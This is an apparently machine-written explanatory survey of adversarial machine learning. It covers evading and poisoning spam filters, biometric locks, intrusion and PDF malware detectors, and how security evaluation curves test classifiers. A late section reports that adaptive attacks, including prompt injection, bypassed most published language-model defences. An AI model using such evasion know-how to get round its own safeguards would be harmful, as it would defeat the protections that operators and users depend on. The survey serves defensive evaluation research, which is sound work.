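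The improved filter uses these assumptions to detect disguised spam. For each incoming email, it calculates how likely it is that a spammer produced the email by disguising a spam message with as little effort as possible. The filter therefore treats an email as suspicious if it barely passes as legitimate and would look like spam without one of its innocent words.

The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost one for each word added, so the spammer could add up to 20 words. When blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as heavily as missing a spam message, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms,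 the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved one missed 164.

These results depend on the spammer behaving exactly as the filter's design assumes. Suppose a spammer adds a few more innocent words than necessary, so that removing any one of them would still leave the email on the legitimate side. The filter checks only for the cheapest disguise that would work, so it treats this email as though nobody had tampered with it. The email gets through, although the spammer has spent slightly more than necessary. Dalvi and colleagues didn't test such a spammer, but they listed attackers who act suboptimally as a problem for future work.

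The two sides also took turns, with the spammer adding words each round and the filter adapting. The game never reached a stable state. Words the spammer added became common in spam and stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them. Once they looked innocent again, the spammer went back to them.

### An attacker who learns by asking

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn from queries. Their attacker starts with one spam email, one legitimate email and a test account behind the filter. The attacker has an ideal version of the spam email in mind, and every departure from it makes the email worse for the attacker. The attacker tries to find an email that passes the filter and is nearly as good as any that could pass.

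The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter to do this. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear classifiers with continuous features, an attacker can get as close as they like to the lowest cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When each feature is either present or absent, even working out whether a given feature can affect the verdict is computationally intractable in general. The attacker can still find an email that costs at most twice the minimum if every change costs the same.

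In practice, Lowd and Meek's algorithm did better than that guarantee. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could disguise an email by changing words from a list. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. In the median run, the spammer changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and in the worst run 50% more. These figures exclude the runs in which the attack never got started, which were 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

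The number of queries was much less favourable to the spammer. Against the easier filter, a spammer with a 23,000-word dictionary needed a median of 119,000 queries to disguise one email with 10 changes. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median fell to 10,000 queries, but the email needed 12 changes. Someone sending 10,000 trial emails to one account might well attract attention. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they say a spammer who knows the subject could use far fewer queries. They leave open whether knowledge gained this way would stay useful if the filter were retrained frequently.

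Secrecy protects a linear filter mainly by making the attacker send queries, so a threat model should state how many the attacker can send and what the attacker learns from each one. Lowd and Meek's spammer can see immediately which emails the filter has blocked, but not every system provides this feedback.

### How real attackers differ from assumed ones

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed research on defending image classifiers against small changes to their inputs, and found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image and may alter its pixels only up to a fixed total amount, usually meant to keep the change invisible. The reviewers then looked for real situations that fit. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

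- **An indistinguishable change** to an input that someone else has chosen.
- **A change that preserves the content.** A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
- **Anything that looks unsuspicious.** Someone banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards take for a real face.
- **Anything with the required content.** A spammer can compose an advertisement from scratch.
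- **Anything at all.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has nobody watching.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no compelling example of an attack in which the changes must be unnoticeable, the kind that most closely matches the rules assumed in the papers it reviewed. In other kinds of attack, attackers might prefer changes that are hard to notice but don't need them. The most common example in the papers was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still considered it unclear how this standard threat model applies to deployed systems.

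Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam and malware from their criticism because that work gave realistic reasons for limiting the attacker. Biggio and Roli want a security test to use the full amount of change the attacker is allowed, rather than the smallest change that works.

Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, raised a different objection, that researchers' attackers are much more sophisticated than real ones. Many research attacks use gradients. A gradient measures how the classifier's score responds to a small change in each feature, so an attacker can use it to find the most helpful changes. Calculating it directly requires the classifier's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved calculating gradients.

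For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), researchers obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning, a method based on many-layered neural networks, to detect phishing websites. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that such detectors look for pages that visually resemble those of well-known brands. In July 2022 the company's detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. The researchers examined such pages by hand, and the paper's website has screenshots of 100 that evaded the detector. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades.

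Apruzzese and colleagues' second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The detector's response also takes time and combines several layers, so a spammer may get no useful feedback. That would defeat the method Lowd and Meek studied. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model should describe the whole system, not just the classifier.

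The third was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past detectors they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners' attack seems to take less effort if only queries are counted, but the third-place team may have spent less time on its attack.

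Researchers rarely measure that cost. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars, and none included the attacker's labour.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work on AI in industry whether outsiders could reach their training data, inputs, outputs and models. All six of the attacks they considered, including evasion and poisoning, were possible against some real systems. But published threat models tended to give attackers too much access. Poisoning studies assumed that the attacker could alter an unrealistically large share of the training data, and studies of evasion without inside knowledge assumed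 too many queries. Practitioners generally let outsiders both submit inputs and see the outputs, or do neither. The researchers recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry. The survey also doesn't show which of the possible attacks outsiders actually attempt.

More recent papers still rely on this evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, argues that gradient attacks are impractical against them because outsiders can't inspect the detectors or easily query them, and because the features constrain one another. It considers simple changes made without feedback more realistic. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients.

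### The case for testing against attackers nobody has seen

Evidence from observed attacks is incomplete because of how the attacks are selected. The 9,000 phishing pages were ones about which the detector was uncertain. If an attacker had pushed a page far to the legitimate side, as Biggio and Roli assume, the detector would have confidently misclassified it, and the page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that attackers never compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could detect when attackers do.

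Attackers' choices also depend on the defences they meet. A phisher has no reason to use gradients if an old trick still works. Spammers moved to images only after filters learned to catch their misspelled words. Simple attacks may therefore show that the current classifier is easy to evade, and a designer who blocks them could face more elaborate ones. Biggio and Roli add that attackers package new techniques into tools that unskilled people can use. Only one person then needs the expertise to invent an attack.

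Testers also have a practical reason to use extra knowledge, which partly makes up for their deadline. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may use trial and error instead of gradients. It assumes that their search would be much the same as its own gradient attack, except that they would try random changes and keep the best. If so, a gradient attack lets the tester find in a short test what a patient attacker might eventually find without gradients.

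None of this justifies making a classifier resist the worst case regardless of the drawbacks. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists invisible changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are the most common.

A designer can test a filter against both kinds of attacker and report the results separately. If the filter fails against misspelled words, the repair is urgent because spammers already use them. If it fails only against someone who knows every weight, the designer has to estimate how long the weights will stay secret, how many queries an attacker would need without them, and how much legitimate mail a repair would block.

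## Simulating an attack and measuring the damage

A threat model describes an attacker who may not have sent anything yet. The tester therefore has no attack data on which to measure the classifier, and has to produce some. Biggio and colleagues set out a four-step procedure for this, which extends the ordinary test on held-out data:

1. Define the attack scenario. The tester states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and derives the best attack from them.
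2. Build a data model. The tester specifies how the attack would change the training data and the data that the classifier meets in use.
3. Construct the training and test sets. The tester produces simulated attack samples and mixes them with ordinary ones in the proportions that the data model gives.
4. Measure performance. The tester trains the classifier on the constructed training set and scores it on the constructed test set, as in any other evaluation.

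The tester goes through all four steps for each scenario of interest. A spam filter might need one run for spammers who disguise words and another for spammers who plant emails in the training data.

### The data model

To model the data under attack, the tester decides whether the attack changes the proportion of malicious samples, what fraction of each class the attacker manipulates, and how manipulation changes a sample's features.

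The fraction matters because the malicious inputs are a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples. Suppose a filter catches 95% of ordinary spam but only 20% of rewritten spam, and spammers rewrite 40% of what they send. The filter's overall detection rate is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65

A held-out test would have given 95%. But the 65% depends on the assumption that spammers rewrite 40% of their emails, and if they rewrite 80%, the rate falls to 35%. Reporting separate rates for ordinary and rewritten spam lets the owner recalculate the overall rate when the proportion changes.

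The framework uses separate distributions for the training data and the test data, since an attack may change one or both. Biggio and colleagues assume that anything the attack doesn't change follows the same distribution as the collected data, so any change in performance is due to the attack. A designer who also expects ordinary mail to change over the years can let the distribution of unaffected samples vary with time. The model can also describe several manipulations at once, such as a fake face and a fake fingerprint, with a separate yes-or-no variable for each.

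### Drawing the samples

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of disguised spam. The tester instead makes a pool of disguised emails and draws from it. The starting point is an ordinary split of the collected data into a training part and a test part. To build a test set, the tester sorts the test part into untouched legitimate samples and untouched malicious samples, and adds a pool of manipulated samples for each class that the attacker can alter. Each sample of the new test set then comes from the same short routine:

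1. Draw the class, legitimate or malicious, with the probabilities p(Y).
2. Draw whether the attacker has manipulated the sample, with the probability p(A | Y) for that class.
3. Pick a sample at random from the matching pool, and leave it in the pool so that it can come up again.
4. Add the sample to the test set with its true class.

For a test set of 10,000 emails that is half spam, with 40% of the spam manipulated, the routine produces about 5,000 legitimate emails, 3,000 untouched spam emails and 2,000 manipulated ones. The tester can build a poisoned training set in the same way. If one of the distributions has a formula, the tester samples from that instead of from a pool.

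Any technique for simulating attacks can fill the pool of manipulated samples, including the improvised ones researchers used before the framework existed. The pool may be small, though. If a tester has 500 spam emails and a fixed rule for rewriting them, the pool holds at most 500 distinct attacks, and drawing 5,000 samples from it would repeat each one about ten times without adding information. In some poisoning attacks, the best sample to plant next depends on those already planted. The tester then draws all the classes and manipulation labels first, fills in the untouched samples, and adds the attack samples one at a time.

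Biggio and colleagues expect the averaged result of a cross-validated attack simulation to have a statistical error similar to that of an ordinary cross-validated test. But averaging reduces only the error that comes from the choice of split, and can't make up for a simulated attack that is weaker than the real one.

### Attacking a five-word filter by hand

For a linear filter, a tester can work out the best attack on paper. Suppose a spam filter knows five words. Three of them indicate spam: "pills" has a weight of +2.0, "cheap" +1.5 and "offer" +1.0. The other two indicate legitimate mail: "meeting" has a weight of −1.2 and "regards" −0.8. The constant w₀, or bias, is −0.5. A message with all the spam words and neither of the legitimate ones scores

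2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 4.0

The filter blocks the message, because only scores below zero count as legitimate.

The spammer can disguise a spam word, as in "che4p", or add a legitimate word, and each counts as one change. With at most n_max changes, the spammer wants to

minimise g(x′) subject to Σ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

Here x is the original message, x′ is the altered one, and the sum counts the words that appear in only one of them. Because each word adds to the score separately, the spammer can solve the problem by going through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest and making every change that lowers the score until the allowance runs out.

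Another filter uses the same five words, with a weight of +1.0 for every spam word, −1.0 for every legitimate word, and a bias of +1.0. The same message again scores 4.0.

| Changes made | Score with uneven weights | Score with weights of ±1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 (disguise "pills") | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 (disguise "cheap") | 2.0 |
| 3 | −0.7 (add "meeting") | 1.0 |
| 4 | −1.7 (disguise "offer") | 0.0 |
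| 5 | −2.5 (add "regards") | −1.0 |

The message gets past the uneven filter after three changes and past the even one after five. A spammer who can make only a few changes does best against a filter that relies on a few heavily weighted words.

Evenness accounts for only one of the two extra changes. The absolute values of the uneven weights add up to 6.5. If a designer spreads the same 6.5 evenly, each weight becomes ±1.3, and a bias of +0.1 brings the message's starting score back to 4.0. The message then passes after four changes, with a score of −1.2. The other extra change comes from the ±1.0 filter's smaller weights and higher bias. A drawback of that bias is that the filter blocks every email that doesn't contain both "meeting" and "regards".

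According to Biggio and Roli, researchers had already proposed rules of thumb for evening out the weights of linear filters before 2010. Later work derived the idea from theory, using regularisation, which adds a penalty on the weights to the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises. Biggio and Roli, who took part in that work, say that a suitable penalty can do significantly better than the earlier methods in spam filtering and malware detection.

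### Security evaluation curves

The table for the five-word filter follows one message, but a tester wants to know how the classifier performs on a whole test set as the attacker makes more changes. A security evaluation curve shows this by plotting the classifier's performance against attack strength. Attack strength can be the number of words changed, the amount of noise added to a picture, or the share of the training data that the attacker controls. The left end of the curve, at zero strength, is the result of an ordinary held-out test.

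For evasion, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the curve as

ρ(ε) = share of test inputs x for which d(x) > ε

where d(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel x, and ε is the attack strength. Suppose that ten spam emails need 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 changed words to pass a filter. The filter catches all ten when nobody attacks. It catches four of them when the spammer may change three words, and two when the spammer may change five. An input that the classifier already mislabels has d(x) = 0, so it counts as a failure at every strength. Poisoning needs more work, because the tester has to retrain the classifier for each point on the curve.

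The formula uses the smallest change that gets a sample past the classifier, whereas Biggio and Roli want the simulated attacker to use the whole allowance. If the threshold is fixed and the attack always finds the best change, both methods give the same curve, because a sample can pass within an allowance only if its smallest successful change fits within it. The results differ when the designer can move the threshold, because samples that only just passed are then easy to catch.

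A curve can change which classifier a designer prefers. Biggio and Roli give a hypothetical example in which the classifier that is more accurate without an attack loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger, so the designer may choose the other one. They also report real curves for the vision system of a humanoid robot, the iCub, which learns to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. One version had a defence that rejected any image whose features were too far from those of the training images. This caused some extra mistakes when there was no attack, but it helped against small changes, so a test at one low strength would have made the defence look successful. It stopped working against larger changes because the altered images had become indistinguishable, in the features the system used, from real images of the wrong object.

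### Three founding experiments

Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a spam filter, a biometric lock and a network intrusion detector. Each demonstration starts from a different attack scenario:

| | Spam filter | Biometric lock | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Evasion | Evasion | Poisoning |
| What the attacker knows | The features, weights and threshold | The victim's identity and which traits the lock checks | The features and the kind of classifier |
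| What the attacker does | Changes up to n_max words in every spam email | Presents a perfect copy of one trait | Adds packets until they form up to half of the training data |
| What the researchers measured | Area under the ROC curve up to 10% false positives | The whole ROC curve | Area under the ROC curve up to 10% false positives |

In both evasion experiments, the attacker manipulates every malicious test sample, so the results describe only the manipulated part of the mixture. If an attacker manipulated fewer samples, the overall damage would be smaller.

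#### Choosing between eight spam filters

The designer in this example has to choose a learning algorithm and a vocabulary. The algorithm can be either a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes, or logistic regression, which fits the weights so that the score predicts the probability of spam. The vocabulary can have 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, so there are eight possible filters.

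Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails, in order of arrival, from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000. They trained every filter on the first 10,000 and tested it on the next 10,000. They then attacked each filter with the method from the five-word example, using larger and larger values of n_max.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, and a designer with only the held-out results could have picked any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates. Every filter's score reached zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, meaning that it caught no spam even at a threshold that blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. Vocabulary size can't fully explain this, because the SVM with the same 20,000 words did worse.

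On the chosen measure, the designer gains this extra robustness without losing accuracy when nobody attacks. How much it would help against real spammers is less certain. The simulated spammer knows every weight, which few real ones would. The researchers also changed the lists of features directly instead of rewriting emails, and they didn't check whether a message with 40 disguised or added words would still read as an advertisement. The ranking comes from a single split of a single collection, so it might be different for another year's mail.

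#### Fooling a lock that checks two traits

Some locks check both a face and a fingerprint. Many people assumed these locks were safer against fakes because an impostor would have to copy both traits. Biggio and colleagues tested this assumption, building on earlier studies that had questioned it.

In the system they simulated, one program compares the visitor's face with the stored face of the person the visitor claims to be, and another does the same for the fingerprint. Each gives a similarity score. The lock then combines the scores in a likelihood ratio:

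p(face score, fingerprint score | genuine user) / p(face score, fingerprint score | impostor)

The lock opens if the ratio is at least a threshold t. The scores came from a public NIST data set of 517 people. Each person had one genuine pair of scores and 516 impostor pairs, from comparisons with everybody else. The researchers used 80% of the pairs for training and 20% for testing.

Making hundreds of rubber fingers is slow, so they simulated the fakes. They assumed that a fake trait would get exactly the same score as the real one. To simulate a fake fingerprint, they took an impostor's face and fingerprint scores and replaced only the fingerprint score with that of a genuine user, chosen at random from the test data.

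They set the threshold so that the lock accepted 90% of genuine users. In the ordinary test, where impostors used no fakes, it accepted 0.1% of them. It accepted about 10% of impostors who used a perfect copy of the victim's face, and about 70% of those who used a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The acceptance rate for genuine users didn't change, because the attack doesn't alter their samples.

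The formula helps to explain why faking one trait can be enough. The researchers treated the two scores as independent within each class, so the likelihood ratio is the ratio for the face multiplied by the ratio for the fingerprint. If the fingerprint score is a thousand times more likely for a genuine user than for an impostor, it outweighs a face score that is a hundred times more likely for an impostor. The more reliable trait therefore influences the decision more, and an impostor gains more by copying it.

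A designer who adds a second sensor therefore shouldn't count on it to stop fakes. Biggio and colleagues conclude that, if the scenario is realistic, the combined system is no more secure than its separate parts. They add that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016) develops this objection. Designers who expect every fake to be perfect may choose a rule for combining scores that sacrifices too much ordinary performance for protection they don't need. The paper proposes estimating how often known kinds of fake succeed, and adding confidence intervals for fakes made with untested materials.

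The experiment also has only one attack strength, since a fake is either perfect or absent. A security evaluation curve for the lock would need fakes of intermediate quality. The figures of 10% and 70% belong at the end of that curve where the attack is strongest. They are also based on few people, because the scores for all the simulated fakes came from a fifth of the 517 genuine pairs, or about a hundred.

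#### Poisoning an intrusion detector

An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic looks different. Its designer trains it on traffic collected from the live network, so an attacker who sends packets during collection can influence what it learns.

Biggio and colleagues used a one-class SVM, which learns from normal examples only. It described each packet, a small unit of network data, by 256 numbers that recorded how often each possible byte value occurred in the packet's contents. The SVM compares packets x and x′ with the function

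K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

which equals 1 for identical packets and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The designer has to choose γ. A large γ makes the function fall quickly, so that each training packet affects the detector's judgement only of packets very similar to it.

The data consisted of about 1.7 million legitimate packets that a web server received over five days in 2006, and 205 malicious samples from a public set of intrusions. The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 packets from the first day and tested it on 20,000 from the second day plus all 205 malicious samples. They then added as many as 20,000 attack packets to the training data.

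The best packet for the attacker to plant has the same byte counts as a later intrusion. An attacker can make one by shuffling the bytes of the intrusion, which keeps the counts but makes the packet harmless. The researchers skipped the shuffling and copied the features of the 205 malicious test samples straight into the training set.

Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. But its performance dropped suddenly as the planted packets increased, and it became worse than γ = 0.01 when they made up about 1% of the training data, or roughly 200 packets alongside the 20,000 legitimate ones. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the planted share passed 30%, and then fell very slightly.

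Biggio and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. With a large γ, the detector forms a separate peak of "normality" around each training packet, including each planted one, and the real intrusions fall under those peaks. With a small γ, the many legitimate packets around an isolated planted packet smooth out its effect. They recommend γ = 0.01, despite its small loss of accuracy, unless the designer is confident that no attacker can plant as much as 1% of the training data.

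The attacker in this experiment has limited knowledge of the detector but a lot of control over its training data. Every planted packet exactly matches an intrusion in the test set, so the attacker must already have planned those intrusions when the training data were collected. At the highest attack strength, the 20,000 planted packets include at most 205 distinct ones, each repeated about a hundred times. A designer might notice this repetition and remove it. The researchers also compared only two values of γ, which they chose to show the difference clearly.

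All three examples show that a held-out test can miss differences that matter under attack. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked the examples to illustrate their own method. Biggio and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework's results depend on the data and that it gives only general guidance on how to simulate an attack, so the tester must still supply knowledge of spam, fingerprints or network traffic.

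### Tools and practice in 2025 and 2026

The Cagliari group and its collaborators released software along with the method. Biggio and colleagues published the code and data for their 2014 experiments on SVMs. *AdversariaLib* (2016) describes its library as the first open-source one for testing machine learning against carefully targeted attacks, though it contained only one kind of evasion attack. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) presented *secml*, which added poisoning and functions that compute security evaluation curves. A current successor, SecML-Torch, works with neural networks built in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. It can simulate evasion and poisoning, and can run several attacks on the same input and keep the most damaging result.

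The curves have not yet replaced single measurements. Scionis and colleagues, who include Biggio, Fumera and Roli, point out that guidelines have long recommended complete curves, while RobustBench measures each classifier at a single attack strength. RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers designed to resist evasion. The team tested 30 such classifiers on 1,000 images each. Twenty sort small pictures into ten classes, and the other ten work on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

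The ranking of classifiers at one attack strength may not hold at others. Scionis and colleagues measured an attack's strength by the Euclidean length of its change to the image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. At the standard strength of 0.5, one classifier still labelled 70.3% of the small images correctly and another 58.9%. At greater strengths the second classifier did better, and over the whole range of strengths it scored slightly higher, at 60.4 against 59.5 on a scale where 100 would match the best result for every image. When the researchers varied the strength, 17 of the 20 classifiers for small images moved by at least five places in the ranking.

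A classifier's ranking also depends on the kind of change. On the small pictures, the classifier that ranked first when an attacker could alter every pixel slightly was in the bottom half when the attacker could alter a few pixels a lot. A designer therefore has to decide which changes a real attacker could make, and how large they could be, before choosing between classifiers. Scionis and colleagues say that a single score for the whole curve can't show whether a classifier is strong against small changes or large ones, and they advise designers to look at the part of the curve that matters for their own use.

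Comparing classifiers' curves can also save work, because a longer search for attacks can only lower a curve. If a new classifier's curve after a short search lies below an established one's after a long search, Scionis and colleagues reject the new one without searching further. In their example, this took 4,000 queries instead of 12,000. The decision holds unless someone finds a better attack on the established classifier, which might lower its curve too.

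*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) uses a similar curve for programs that read a response and decide whether it confirms a security weakness. Attack strength is the share of the response's text that the attacker can write, and the curve shows how often the attacker can produce a false confirmation. It counts only the cases that the program got right before the attack, whereas the curves of Scionis and colleagues count every input. This choice can change how a result looks. Suppose an attack lowers a spam filter's detection rate from 80% to 40%. The filter now misses 60% of all spam, but the attack succeeds on half of the spam the filter used to catch.

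The same paper sets a minimum size for a rise in the curve before anyone draws conclusions from its shape. The rise must exceed the largest of 0.05, 2/n and

2√(F(1 − F)/n)

where F is the average rate of false confirmations and n is the number of cases behind each point. With 100 cases per point and an average rate of 50%, a rise of less than ten percentage points could be noise. A designer comparing two spam filters needs a similar check before preferring one for a small difference between their curves.

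Even with enough data, a curve depends on the strength of the attack that produced it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a project that used curves to compare 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, with the same limit on queries. For each classifier, it combined the best results of all the attacks into a single lowest curve, then scored each attack by how close it came to that curve. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, on the same set of small pictures. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to details such as the number of restarts, which are fresh attempts from new starting points. A tester who used the weaker version would have drawn a much higher curve and concluded that the classifier was far more robust than it was.

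## Why a designer's own test can miss weaknesses

A simulated attack can fail because the classifier is strong or because the attack is weak, and the test result looks the same either way. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that they had designed themselves. Almost every attempt failed, and they concluded that the detector was remarkably robust. Three years later, another team took 500 malicious files and found a variant of each that evaded the detector.

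### The PDF detector that seemed robust

A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, images and scripts. The two researchers presented their detector in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. It uses only the paths through the tree, such as the path to a script that runs when the file opens, and ignores what the objects contain. Each path is a feature that is either present or absent. The classifier is an SVM with the same similarity function K as the network intrusion detector, so its score is not a simple weighted sum of the features. In an ordinary cross-validated test, it missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and blocked 10 of 90,834 harmless ones.

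Šrndić and Laskov assumed that the attacker knew the whole model but could only add content, because removing parts of a malicious file might stop it from working. They picked the harmless file that the detector classified most confidently and copied all its features onto each of 5,000 malicious samples. The detector missed 30 of these, up from 28 before the attack. They reported this as a success rate of 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack cut a linear SVM's detection rate to about 50%. They had no rigorous explanation for the difference, but suspected that the nonlinear classifier was robust because its transformation of the features would be hard for an attacker to invert.

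The attack suits a linear classifier, where a path with a negative weight lowers the score whatever else the file contains. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one path depends on the others. Suppose a much simpler detector gives each file the label of the closest of three training files, where distance is the number of paths on which two files differ. The malicious training file has ten paths, the two harmless ones have six and fifteen, and no two of them share a path. If an attacker copies the six harmless paths into the malicious file, the result differs from the original malicious file in six paths and from the six-path harmless file in ten, so the detector blocks it. If the attacker copies the fifteen paths instead, the result differs from the original in fifteen paths and from the fifteen-path harmless file in ten, so it passes. A tester who tried only the six-path file would wrongly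 conclude that copying doesn't work.

An attack tailored to a nonlinear classifier has to find the changes that lower each particular file's score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to do this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). They trained classifiers on the counts of about 100 keywords in each PDF file and set the threshold to block 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker could only add content. A linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. The attack could also evade nonlinear SVMs, but it needed more additions.

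The neural networks in the same experiment at first looked much more robust than the SVMs. But the search had stalled after a few steps because, far from the decision boundary, a network's score hardly changes when a feature changes, so the gradient is almost zero. The researchers then added a term that steered the search towards files resembling harmless ones, and the resulting files evaded the networks far more often. If they had stopped after the first run, they would have overestimated the networks' robustness.

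Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, tested the original detector, by then called Hidost, and another called PDFrate. Their simulated attacker saw only the score of each submitted file, but could remove or change content as well as add it. A separate program checked that the altered files were still malicious. The attacker's search found versions of all 500 starting files that evaded each detector. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) later reported the same success rate on the same 500 files with a different search.

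The 100% figure covers only malicious PDFs that Xu and colleagues' software could take apart and rebuild without breaking them. They also assumed the detector wouldn't learn from the attacker's queries. Even so, their result contradicts the idea that malicious content is hard to hide from this detector.

Šrndić and Laskov measured how well one attack worked on two classifiers and took the difference as a property of the classifiers. Biggio and Roli explain that this inference was wrong because a system's resistance to an attack that wasn't designed for it is not meaningful evidence of how it would do against a stronger one. Xu and colleagues are careful to avoid this mistake with their own method. They say that if their search succeeds, the classifier is clearly not robust, but if it fails, a skilled attacker might still make changes that a random search would miss.

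### Attacks designed for a particular defence

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) distinguishes a static evaluation, which tests whether a fixed attack fails against a defence, from an adaptive one, in which the attacker knows the defence and can change the attack in response. The paper tests defences against privacy attacks that try to tell whether particular data were used for training. One defence removes telltale entries, or tokens, from a language model's vocabulary. It reduced the area under the ROC curve to 0.548 for the original attack, where 0.5 means guessing. When the researchers adapted the attack, the area rose to 0.694, so the defence had removed much less of the telltale information than the static result suggested.

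Several teams have attacked other people's published defences in this way. Carlini and Wagner examined methods for detecting altered inputs in 2017. Athalye and colleagues published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues examined a larger set of defences in 2020. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports the results of these three studies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports the results of Zhan and colleagues on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to take control of a language model. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), is the broadest recent study of defences for language models.

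| Study | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | Adaptive attacks evaded all 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks got past all seven |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | Adaptive attacks broke all 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | Attacks bypassed all eight, with success rates above 50% |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | None was robust, and attacks on most succeeded more than 90% of the time |

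A defence with obfuscated gradients makes the gradient useless to the attacker but leaves the classifier's mistakes in place. An attacker can still find those mistakes by estimating the gradient another way or by searching without one. The neural networks in the PDF experiment had a natural form of this problem. The other two defences in the 2018 study didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, but that doesn't prove they resist every attack.

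Designers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The researchers think language-model defences are now tested less well than image classifiers were a decade earlier, because many designers reuse fixed lists of prompts that worked on older models. For two of the defences, the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

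These results show that an attack success rate near zero in a designer's own test is weak evidence of robustness, but they don't show how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they tested each defence alone, although a company might combine several. Some of the twelve defences are changes to a model's instructions or training rather than classifiers. Researchers may also prefer to re-test defences they expect to break, so the table can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail.

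A few defences have held up better. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training, which adds simulated attacks to the training data, still gives real protection in adaptive tests. But it is hard to apply to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

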